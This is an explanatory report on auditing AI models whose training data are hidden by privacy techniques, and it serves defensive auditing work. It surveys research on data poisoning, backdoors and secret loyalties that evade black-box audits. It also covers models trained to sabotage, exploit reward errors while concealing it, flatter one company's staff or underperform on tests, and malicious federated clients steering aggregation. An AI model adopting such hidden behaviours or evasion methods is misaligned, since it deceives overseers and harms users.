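# Training-Data Privacy and the Auditing of AI Models

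## Training-data privacy and what an auditor looks for

Training-data privacy is the protection of the people and organisations whose records are used to train an AI model. Several privacy techniques let a developer train a model on records that the developer cannot read. An auditor is anyone charged with finding out what shaped a model, such as a regulator, an outside evaluator, or a reviewer on the developer's own staff. Often the most direct way to find out is to read the training data, but a technique that prevents an engineer from seeing a medical scan also prevents an auditor from seeing it, unless the technique's designers have made an exception for auditors.

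Four American cancer centres train models together without pooling their records. Their Cancer AI Alliance covers more than a million patients, according to Dana-Farber, the Boston member. The alliance uses federated learning, in which each client (here, a cancer centre) keeps its own data and sends a central server only a model update, which is the change to the model computed from that data. The alliance hopes to learn about cancers so rare that no single centre sees enough of them.

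*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack on a network of this kind. Someone compromises one hospital out of 20 to 50, and the shared model starts to misread rare cancers at every member hospital.

It would be hard for anyone to find out why the model fails. The organisation that runs the server has never seen the scans. The other hospitals can inspect only their own archives, where nothing is wrong. The hospital where the problem began could check its archive, but it may be responsible, or may not know that one of its staff is. A regulator with a copy of the model can establish that it fails but may still not know the cause. Abtahi and colleagues estimate, based on their own expert judgement, that detection would probably take more than a year.

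### How data shape a model, and what can go wrong

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025), written for a general audience by Fred Hutch, the alliance's Seattle member, compares a model to a commuter's mental map, which each trip to work corrects a little. In training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far its answer is from the right one, and adjusts the parameters to bring the next answer closer. It repeats this a vast number of times. The adjustments accumulate, and training software does not normally record which example changed which parameter, so an auditor cannot tell where a behaviour came from just by inspecting the finished model.

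Auditors look for poisoned data, which are training examples that someone has placed or altered to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. In the laboratory studies that Abtahi and colleagues reviewed, 100 to 500 poisoned examples could compromise a model, and the number did not grow with the size of the dataset. In their example, 250 images in a million are poisoned. An auditor who sampled 1,000 of those million images at random would have about a 22 per cent chance of drawing even one poisoned image, and would then have to recognise it. The auditor would need a sample of about 12,000 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

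A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests miss it because their inputs do not contain the trigger. Poisoned data can introduce a backdoor, but in federated learning a dishonest participant can also introduce one by tampering with its model update directly, without altering its training records. Finding no poisoned data therefore does not rule out a backdoor.

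Value-shaping content is harder to identify. It is training data that shifts a model's preferences, loyalties or character, whether or not anyone intended it, and no single example need be false or malicious. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the nearest well-documented case, in which the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its uses of "goblin". A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had been scoring creature metaphors higher, and the habit then spread to responses where nobody had chosen the setting. Some of the model's own outputs had probably gone back into later training data and reinforced the habit. This was a verbal habit rather than a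 value, but a preference could probably spread in the same way.

### Which data, what was in them, and what they did

OpenAI could solve its puzzle because its staff had access to everything. They could ask which data went into training, what those data contained, and how the data affected the model. These are separate questions, and an auditor who can answer one well may be unable to answer the others.

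To establish which data is being audited without showing anyone a record, a developer usually uses a commitment, a short value that fixes a dataset without revealing it. If someone later swaps a file, the value no longer matches. A zero-knowledge proof can build on the commitment to prove that a statement about the data is true while revealing nothing else. The commitment matters because people under audit may hand over something other than the data they trained on. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a universally trusted auditor with full access gets a distorted result if the parties change their data, by accident or on purpose, between training and audit. If the developer does not cooperate, the auditor can fall back on membership inference, which uses only the model to test whether a given record was in its training data.

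Data can come from a verified source and still be wrong. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather report, where a trusted computer can guarantee that the report came from a particular website but not that it is accurate. Similarly, a hospital's scans may be exactly the ones it committed to and still have the wrong labels.

*Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2019) lists the data that engineers normally inspect: random examples before training, examples a model gets wrong, words outside its vocabulary, and records from groups it serves badly. Engineers cannot inspect any of these in federated learning. The Google researchers simulated a phone keyboard with a bug that joined the first two words of some sentences. Developers would see the rate of unknown words jump,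 but could not see the words themselves, which stayed on people's phones. The researchers therefore trained a second model to generate artificial examples, with a mathematical limit on what it could reveal about any one person. Its most likely "unknown words" included "i have" and "i am", which exposed the bug. However, the simulated bug occurred at a rate of 10 per cent. A method that obscures whatever only a few people contribute would probably also obscure a few hundred poisoned examples from one source.

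An auditor cannot determine how training data affected a model just by reading the dataset, because offensive text may have no effect on the model's behaviour and harmless-looking text can change it. When OpenAI searched the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins, but the root cause of the model's own goblin mentions was the reward signal, which is not part of that dataset. Staff identified the cause by comparing outputs from the training process that contained creature words with outputs that did not.

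### What each technique hides, and from whom

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use "structured transparency" to mean arranging technology and rules so that agreed parties learn only agreed facts. Their paper, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, distinguishes input privacy, which hides data while somebody processes them, from output privacy, which prevents anyone from recovering the data from the result. An envelope gives a letter input privacy because the postal service can carry the letter without reading it. The letter has output privacy if the writer leaves out anything that would let the recipient deduce more than the writer meant to share. In machine learning, the result is the finished model. Input privacy therefore limits an auditor who asks for the records, while output privacy limits one who has only the model and tries to recover the data from it.

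Federated learning lets each client read its own raw records but hides them from the server's operator and the other clients. On its own, it gives rather weak input privacy. *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), produced by the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) with the US standards institute NIST, describes experiments in which researchers rebuilt near-perfect copies of training images from model updates. When the clients are hospitals, this leakage is alarming for patients but of some use to an auditor, who can at least compare one hospital's update with another's.

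Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server compute the sum of the clients' updates without revealing any single update. If three hospitals send 2, 5 and −1, the server gets only the total, 6, which 1, 1 and 4 would also produce. The server's operator can therefore no longer rebuild one hospital's scans from its update, but also cannot tell which hospital sent a bad update.

Multi-party computation is a cryptographic technique that lets several parties compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. In common designs, each computing party holds only fragments of the data that reveal nothing on their own, and the inputs stay secret unless too many parties collude. As a result, there may be no machine on which an auditor could open the combined dataset.

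Homomorphic encryption lets a company compute on encrypted records without seeing their contents. It requires heavy computation, whereas multi-party computation requires heavy traffic between the parties. Both provide only input privacy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of cryptographic training methods, notes that neither stops the finished model from leaking information about its training data.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one person's data, can change the output of a computation. Engineers usually achieve it by adding random noise, and a smaller value of the parameter epsilon means stronger protection. Anyone who holds a model trained this way can learn very little from it about any one person. Whether anyone can still read the raw records depends on who adds the noise. In what *SoK* calls the central model, people give their raw data to a trusted party,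 which adds the noise, so an auditor could in principle read the records there. In the local model, each person adds noise before sending anything, so the collector never has the original data.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. Through remote attestation, the hardware provides a signed statement of exactly which program is running inside. Google has moved training for its Android keyboard to this design. As *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains, phones used to send model updates under secure aggregation. They now send the training data itself, encrypted, and only enclaves running a published program can get the keys. Outsiders can read the program but not what people typed, and Google cannot read what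 they typed either, as long as the hardware protections work. Google still calls this federated learning because in 2024 it redefined the term around control over the data instead of their location, so an auditor who hears the term should ask where the data are.

### Personal privacy and trade secrecy

Patients have good reason not to want another stranger, even a well-meaning one, reading their files. Removing names does little to protect them. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026) describes how a researcher used the voter roll to identify the "anonymous" health records of William Weld, governor of Massachusetts. A genome is close to a unique identifier, and it also reveals information about relatives who never consented. People with rare diseases are especially exposed because so few records resemble theirs, yet they are the patients cancer centres most want to learn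 from. Giving an auditor a copy of the data adds another risk, because no technical barrier prevents whoever holds it from using it for a second purpose.

Firms have a different interest in secrecy, because a dataset may have cost a great deal to assemble and its composition shows a competitor how to build a similar model. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) lists trade secrets and data privacy as separate arguments that sceptics make against transparency in AI. Developers can invoke both, sometimes together, and an auditor should separate them. One way is to ask whether the objection would still apply if the dataset described no people. A list of sources, with their sizes, licences and filtering rules, will seldom identify anybody, so a refusal to show it is about business. A confidentiality agreement or a regulator's order can deal with that objection.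 But patients' privacy is not the firm's to trade away, and an agreement between firm and auditor does not remove the intrusion. Google's keyboard system treats the two concerns separately. The program that enforces the privacy promise is public, while a developer may keep secret a step that transforms each user's data, provided that the step works on one user at a time.

The case for examining private training data is that the people at risk from an unexamined dataset are mostly not the people whose privacy is at stake. A patient in Seattle can be misdiagnosed because of records in Baltimore that neither the patient nor the doctor will ever see. The network also can't be relied on to detect problems without an audit. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) warns that there is often no observable difference between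 a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data. Some developers also have to examine their data. Lycklama and colleagues give the example of banks that want to train a credit-risk model together. The banks must hide customers' records from one another, and the EU's AI Act requires them to be able to account for the model.

Lycklama and colleagues describe giving a trusted auditor full access as the general practice, but it gives up much of the privacy that the banks set out to protect. Privacy and auditing conflict less than this suggests. Patients mind a stranger reading their records, but an auditor seldom needs to know who a patient is, only whether a batch of scans has the wrong labels.

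### "Privacy auditing" is something else

The word "audit" has a second meaning in this field, where "privacy auditing" usually refers to testing whether a model leaks its training data. *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction* (2026) uses it in that sense, for membership inference tests on models trained across several medical institutions. The external auditors whom Daly and colleagues have in mind also check a privacy promise, by reading the published program to confirm that it applies differential privacy as claimed. They could do this perfectly without learning whether the keyboard data was poisoned.

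The two kinds of auditor can want opposite results from membership inference. An auditor checking for leaks hopes that the test fails, while one trying to establish whether a suspect batch of records went into a model hopes that it works.

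## What an auditor can find with the training data and without it

An auditor who can read every training record still has to find the ones that matter, and these can be a tiny fraction of a large language model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the models write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The backdoor did not take hold with 100 documents, but it did with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

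Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make bigger models harder to poison. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents supplied 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that turns a general model into an assistant or a specialist, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data. But 250 is not a universal threshold, because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the model's language from English to German.

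Subtler behaviours seem to need more poison. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned models to have a secret loyalty, meaning that they covertly advance the interests of a particular person or group. Their models encouraged users to take extreme action that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. Fewer than 1,000 examples were enough to train a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase, while the loyalty needed a training file of about 60,000, including examples of when not to act. An auditor who can read the data is much more likely to find poison on that scale.

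### Sampling and filtering

Souly and colleagues trained their largest models on 260 billion tokens. If that corpus consisted of 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents would be about one in a million. The chance that an auditor draws *n* documents at random and finds them all clean is roughly (1 − 250/260,000,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* reaches about 3.1 million. A sample of that size would contain three poisoned documents on average, and reading it at one minute per document would take one person about 26 years of full-time work.

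Software can scan the whole corpus instead, but the main problem is then false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean documents would flag about 260,000 of them. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in a thousand would be poisoned. Checking the flagged documents at a minute each would take one person a little over two years of work, which a team could manage. The filter would therefore be much better than random sampling, provided its designer has a good idea of what the poisoned documents look like.

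An AI model can help search training data for poison without a precise description of what to look for. Lamerton and Roger drew 100 conversations at random from each of several training sets and asked an AI monitor to rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. Five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned when 12.5 per cent of the set was poisoned, as was one of the three with the top rating when the share was 3.125 per cent. Lamerton and Roger point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation.

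This result does not carry over to poison at one document in a million. A sample of 100 would almost certainly contain none, so the monitor would have to read the whole training set. In each of the three diluted training sets that Lamerton and Roger tested, the monitor also gave its top rating to two innocent conversations out of roughly 90. That is a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent, though the samples were very small. At that rate, a monitor reading 260 million documents would flag more than five million innocent ones.

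### Checking labels

An attacker can poison an image dataset by changing only its labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attack that changes 3 per cent of the labels in a collection of 50,000 small photographs. The trained model misclassified 99.7 per cent of images from the targeted category that carried the trigger. An auditor looking through the training data would see ordinary photographs of dogs and trucks, a few of them mislabelled.

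A common check for wrong labels compares each image's label with the labels of the images most similar to it. The check measures similarity using numerical descriptions of the images, which usually come from the model trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam ran the check twice, changing only the source of the descriptions. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.546 with descriptions from the poisoned model and 0.967 with descriptions from a public model that had not been trained on the labels. The poisoned model's descriptions worked poorly because the model had learned to treat the wrong labels as right.

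Such checks also delete clean data. In one test, the strongest published defence removed the backdoor but deleted 20 per cent of the images in every category. A check that used the independent model deleted 6 per cent and left the retrained model more accurate and harder to attack. On three harder pairs of categories, however, about a quarter of the attack remained. Dey and Islam also found cases where the check with the better AUC left the more dangerous model, so an auditor should ask to see the model retrained and tested after the cleaning. All of this requires someone to process the images and labels together, which a hospital network may not allow.

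### Training data that look innocent

Content that shapes a model's values may contain no errors for a reader to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave models hidden behaviours in two ways. One was training on conversations in which an assistant displayed the behaviour, and the other was training on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a fictitious AI system had displayed it. When the model was then instructed to act as that system, it displayed the behaviour.

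Read alone, one of these documents looks like a report about a chatbot that flatters its users, or one that is sceptical of AI regulation. Such reports exist and are harmless, but 40,000 of them about the same system are a sign of trouble. An auditor would therefore do better to count the themes of a corpus than to judge its documents one at a time.

Counting themes would not help an auditor detect subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which a researcher tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, then has it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trains on those sequences, which never mention cats, and sometimes comes to favour cats as well. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.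 Schrodi and colleagues later reproduced it in one of Google's Gemma models.

It is unclear how much an auditor should worry about this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. If that is right, the danger comes mostly from this kind of fine-tuning and much less from training a model from scratch. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so the GPT results are hard to interpret. The effect may also require a teacher and a student with the same architecture, which would make it less useful to an outside attacker but not to a developer who trains new models on the output of old ones.

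Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a bias spread across a whole dataset survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, while audits of the finished model sometimes detected it. Full access to the data is therefore not enough to clear a model. When training data is synthetic, an auditor should also ask which model generated it and what instructions that model was given.

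### How much the data add

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of how much access to training data helps an auditor. Some AI companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data, and a customer can use this service to remove a model's safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on harmful datasets and five on harmless ones. No single example in the harmful datasets would have set off an ordinary content filter. An AI agent then audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave a risk score from 0 to 10.

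| What the agent could use | Harmful models detected, at 1% false alarms | Harmful models detected, at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model, before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The training data and questions to the model | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The data with summaries, questions, tailored tests and code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

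The right-hand column is more reliable. The researchers ran only 100 audits of harmless models with each set of tools, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means one false alarm. When they withheld the ability to run code, detection at the 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell from 56.2 to 4.2 per cent, while detection at the 5 per cent rate hardly changed.

In that column, an agent with the data and all its tools caught about twice as many harmful models as one with only the standard test. The data helped mainly by showing the agent what to ask. Several models gave harmful answers only when a request contained a trigger or was written in a particular code. The standard test contained neither, so these models passed it. An agent that had read the training examples could work out the trigger or code, use it in its own questions, and get the harmful answer.

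Reading a handful of examples was not always enough. In one dataset only 1 per cent of the examples were harmful, and the agent usually missed them until it could use a summary of the whole file. The model that had learned subliminally was the hardest to detect. When a second agent reviewed ten separate audits that had used only the data and questions, the detection rate at 1 per cent false alarms rose from 20.3 to 50.7 per cent. Ten quick audits and a review may therefore be a better use of a limited budget than one audit with more tools.

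Egler and colleagues assumed that the model was harmless before fine-tuning and that the auditor could compare it with the fine-tuned version. An auditor of a model trained from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with and far more data to read.

### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of human auditors called an auditing game, in which one team trains a model with a secret flaw and other teams try to discover it. The model had learned to exploit errors in the scoring system that developers use to train assistants, and not to admit doing so. Three of the four auditing teams discovered the flaw. The team that failed could only question the model, without access to its training data or internal workings.

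This is suggestive but weak evidence for the value of training data, since it rests on one model and four teams, and the successful teams could also examine the model's internals. People cannot replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it many times, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in 2025. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, while many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings won 42 per cent of the time. Two kinds of tool were key to winning: a search engine for the training data, and interpretability tools, which examine the activity inside a model while it processes text. The win rates may be inflated because Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents.

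AuditBench, the successor that Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, tests auditing without the training data. It contains 56 models, each of which has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to disclose it. An AI agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent used only ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text rather than as conversation. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse than this tool.

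Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an auditor who gives a regulator ten suspicions, nine of them false, has established little. Every model in the main test also had something to find, so a false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from the results. Agents succeeded far more often with models trained on descriptions of a behaviour than with models trained on examples of it, a difference that is not visible in the overall average. For the hardest group, average success across the tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who does not know how a developer trained a model cannot tell which group it belongs to.

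One of these models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Agents with ordinary tools rarely noticed this. Another tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data was full of such users. Agents with this tool identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor can therefore learn something about training data without seeing it, although Sheshadri and colleagues chose a behaviour tied to a particular kind of user, which made it easier to trace.

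Human judgement still made a difference when Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested Anthropic's own auditing procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to study the results. He sorted all five correctly, while the agent's own report and scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs.

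The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements that they intended sabotage. It lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into a summary and an average score. An auditor who receives a summary from an automated tool should ask for the individual conversations with the worst scores and read them. The three models had not been trained in concealment, so Treutlein and colleagues present the result as a minimum standard. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, in which models deliberately underperformed on tests and questioning them was not enough to identify them.

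### Looking for poison in a finished model

Questioning can completely fail to reveal a secret loyalty. Under the right conditions, the three main versions of the models with a secret loyalty acted on it about 70 per cent of the time. Lamerton and Roger tried five fixed ways of questioning them, first with an auditor who knew only that a hidden objective was possible, then with one who suspected a secret loyalty, and then with one who also knew what kind of user would activate it. None of the more than 3,000 answers revealed the loyalty. An automated auditing agent also could not reliably distinguish the models from unmodified ones.

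Without the training data, detection improved only a little when the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. The best technique then succeeded in 17 per cent of answers from one model, and no technique exceeded 3.3 per cent in the versions with diluted poison. An auditor could test every combination of listed politicians and conditions, but the number of tests would soon become impractical. Some unpoisoned models also gave answers that looked loyal when a question was extreme enough, so each test would need an unpoisoned model for comparison. The AI monitor that read 100 training conversations, by contrast, found examples of the same poison without knowing whom the model favoured.

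An auditor does better when the poison leaves a repeated pattern in the model's answers and a clean earlier version of the model is available. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for poison that makes a model insert particular content whenever it performs a particular task, such as naming a certain country in every short poem. The task itself sets off the behaviour, without a trigger phrase. The audit compares a fine-tuned model with its base model in two steps. It first runs both models on 141 kinds of task and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. It then collects both models' answers on those tasks and searches for words that appear in at least 60 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the base model's.

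The researchers tested the audit on 216 poisoned models. In the main set of 108, it identified the right task for 56. In many of the others, the poisoning had largely failed. The audit identified the right task for 45 of the 53 models in which the attack had worked, and it wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. It requires little computation, since generating a fine-tuned model's answers on one task took a little over two minutes on a high-end processor.

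The audit depends heavily on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Testing all 141 tasks for repeated words, without the first step, took about 31 times as long and flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because harmless fine-tuning also makes models repeat certain words. The audit also did worse when the harmless part of the training data covered many tasks. With 20 such tasks, it found the poison in 8 of 12 models. With 40 or 100, it found the poison in at most two, unless the auditor examined a longer shortlist, which took more than three times as much work.

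Sun and colleagues designed their method for content that recurs in the same words. It would probably miss a loyalty that the model expresses in different words each time, or a general shift in the model's character. The method is still attractive for a hospital network that fine-tunes a public model, because the auditor can download the base model and doesn't need patient records.

### Membership inference

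An auditor may have a suspect batch of records and want to know whether the model was trained on it. Membership inference can address that question without the developer's help, if the auditor can obtain the probability the model assigns to each token. It relies on the fact that training on a text makes a model slightly better at predicting that text. For a language model, the test has four steps.

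1. The auditor runs the suspect document *d* through the model and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The average of the logarithms of these probabilities, *L*(*d*), measures how well the model predicts the document.
2. Formulaic documents are easy for any model to predict. The auditor therefore calculates the same average with a reference model that never trained on the document, and subtracts it: *s*(*d*) = *L*target(*d*) − *L*reference(*d*).
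3. The auditor calculates *s* for similar documents that were certainly not in the training data, and sets a threshold that only 1 per cent of them exceed.
4. If the suspect document exceeds the threshold, the auditor treats it as a probable member of the training data, accepting that 1 per cent of innocent documents would also exceed it.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether membership inference works on large language models, and much of the disagreement is about how to evaluate it. Many studies took documents from before a model's training cut-off as members and later documents as non-members. But later documents discuss later events, so a test can separate the two groups by subject matter alone. Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers that did not use the model could beat the published tests on several of these collections. A test may therefore score well on such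 a collection without detecting membership, and a poor score may only mean that the test was weak.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) addressed the second possibility with one of the strongest known tests, which requires the auditor to train many reference models. They applied it to models of up to one billion parameters. The test worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

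In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) dealt with the first problem by assigning membership in the training data at random. They matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data. They then repeated a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training that covers 50 billion tokens, which was possible because the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the model's training data and recipe. The institute's original model had trained on the same data apart from these insertions, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

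For documents that the model saw once, training raised the probability of each token by about 2 per cent on average. In 85 per cent of pairs, the document used in training gained more than its partner. But the gain varies so much between documents that it seldom shows whether a particular one was used. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the basic test caught 3.8 per cent of the training documents, and a refined version caught 8.8 per cent. Tests without a reference model caught at most 1.6 per cent, barely better than picking at random.

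Even these figures overstate the test's reliability when members are rare. If one in 500 of the documents examined was in the training data, more than 99 out of 100 documents that the basic test flagged would be false positives. A court or regulator should not accept such a result as proof that a developer used a given document. The main exception in the experiment was short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The test identified 52 per cent of these when the researchers set a separate threshold for them.

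Training data is easier to detect in batches than in single documents, because the variation between documents averages out. With the almost perfect reference, the test needed 13 matched pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection had been part of training, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. No outside auditor would have that reference, but the test needed only 14 pairs with a second model trained from the published recipe, with the data in a different order. It needed 87 with an earlier published version of the same model.

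An auditor's conclusion depends on the choice of comparison documents. Scientific papers that were not in the training data also became easier for the model to predict, because it had trained on similar papers. This shift was 0.042 on the logarithmic scale of *L*, larger than the 0.023 effect of membership itself. An auditor who compared a hospital's records with general medical text could conclude that the model had trained on those records when it had only trained on similar ones from another hospital. Collecting more records would not correct the mistake, because the shift affects all of them in the same direction.

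Repetition makes detection much easier. For papers that the model saw once, twice, four times and eight times, the basic test caught 6, 14, 41 and 79 per cent, although each of the repeated groups contained only about 100 pairs. Detection gets harder as training continues. Documents from the early part of this training stage had lost at least 79 per cent of their peak effect by its end. The later training that turns the model into an assistant did less damage, leaving 89 per cent of the average effect. Banaei and colleagues studied one small model and one stage of its training, so these rates are more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting results on commercial models.

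The main limitation of membership inference in a poisoning investigation is that it can only test data the auditor already suspects, such as a bad batch that a hospital has found in its archive. An auditor who is involved before training begins can ask each contributor to hold back a random share of its records, which can later serve as non-members from the same source as the training data. If the developer used differential privacy, it limits how well any such test can work. A cooperative developer may be able to prove cryptographically which data went into training, so that the auditor would not have to infer it.

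## Federated learning: auditing contributions that the server cannot see

In federated learning, what an auditor can find out depends mostly on whether the server receives each client's model update or, under secure aggregation, only the sum of the updates.

### One training round

Training takes many rounds, often thousands. Each round has four steps.

1. The server chooses some or all of the clients and sends them the current model, *w*ₜ.
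2. Each client trains the model for a short time on its own records.
3. Each client *i* sends back its update, Δᵢ.
4. The server averages the *n* updates and adds the result to the model: *w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + (Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)/*n*.

A federated network of phones may have millions of clients and use a small random group of them in each round, while a network of hospitals has perhaps a few dozen and normally uses all of them in every round.

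An auditor with access to the server can check a good deal without seeing the clients' training records. The server's logs should record which clients took part in each round and which program and model they received. The auditor can test the shared model after every round to see when a behaviour first appears. If the updates arrive unprotected, the auditor can also compare their sizes and directions, and look for supposedly independent clients that sent nearly identical updates.

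However, none of this shows that a client trained on genuine records, or trained at all. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that federated learning frameworks do not verify the training, so a dishonest client can send any numbers.

### Why averaging fails, and what filters do instead

Suppose clients A, B and C send updates of 1, 2 and 30. (A real update contains one number for every parameter, but one is enough here.) The average is 11, far from what A and B sent. If C knows the other two numbers, it can choose the average. To make it 100, for example, C sends 297.

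Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every linear rule has this weakness. A linear rule multiplies each update *V*ᵢ by a fixed non-zero weight λᵢ and adds up the products. Whatever result *U* the last client wants, it can get exactly that by sending

*V*ₙ = (*U* − λ₁*V*₁ − … − λₙ₋₁*V*ₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

Adjusting the weights helps only if the server gives the malicious client a weight of zero, which requires knowing which client is malicious. The proof assumes that this client knows every other client's update, but in practice it seldom needs to. Late in training the honest updates are small, so one very large update outweighs them.

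Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to any one client. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, which is 2 in the example. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which again gives 2. Blanchard and colleagues' rule, Krum, compares whole updates. It scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest score. If at most *f* of *n* clients are malicious, Krum uses the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, and *n* must be greater than 2*f* + 2.

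Krum therefore needs at least five clients to withstand one malicious one. If five clients send 1, 2, 3, 5 and 30, Krum scores each value by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The value 30 scores 25² + 27² = 1,354. The value 2 has the lowest score, 1² + 1² = 2, so the server uses it.

All these rules treat unusual updates as suspicious, which is unfair to honest clients with unusual data. Krum's guarantee assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. If only one hospital in a network treats many patients with a rare cancer, its updates will differ from the others', and a filter may discard them round after round, excluding the most valuable cases from training.

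*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared aggregation rules on an image task with 1,000 clients whose data differed. Averaging and the trimmed mean both reached an accuracy of 86.6 per cent, and the median reached 84.2 per cent. Krum reached only 46.9 per cent, but a variant that averages several selected updates reached 86.2 per cent. An auditor should therefore ask which rule a network uses and how often that rule has rejected each client.

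A filter can also make the opposite mistake and accept malicious updates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnCAgg* that honest updates can be scattered while carefully made malicious ones form a tight cluster, which a filter may mistake for the honest majority. Their solution takes its reference points from a few clients that the server already trusts. In *GuardFed*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead compare each update with a model that the server trains on a small clean dataset. An auditor could help supply either reference, but the reference would have to represent the unusual hospitals too. Even then, passing a filter is weak evidence of honesty, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues produced backdoored updates that passed fairly sophisticated detectors.

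### How secure aggregation removes the check

Filters must inspect individual updates, which can reveal a lot about the user. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model with a separate parameter for each word. A word's parameter changes only when the user types that word, so anyone who sees a phone's update can list the words its owner recently typed.

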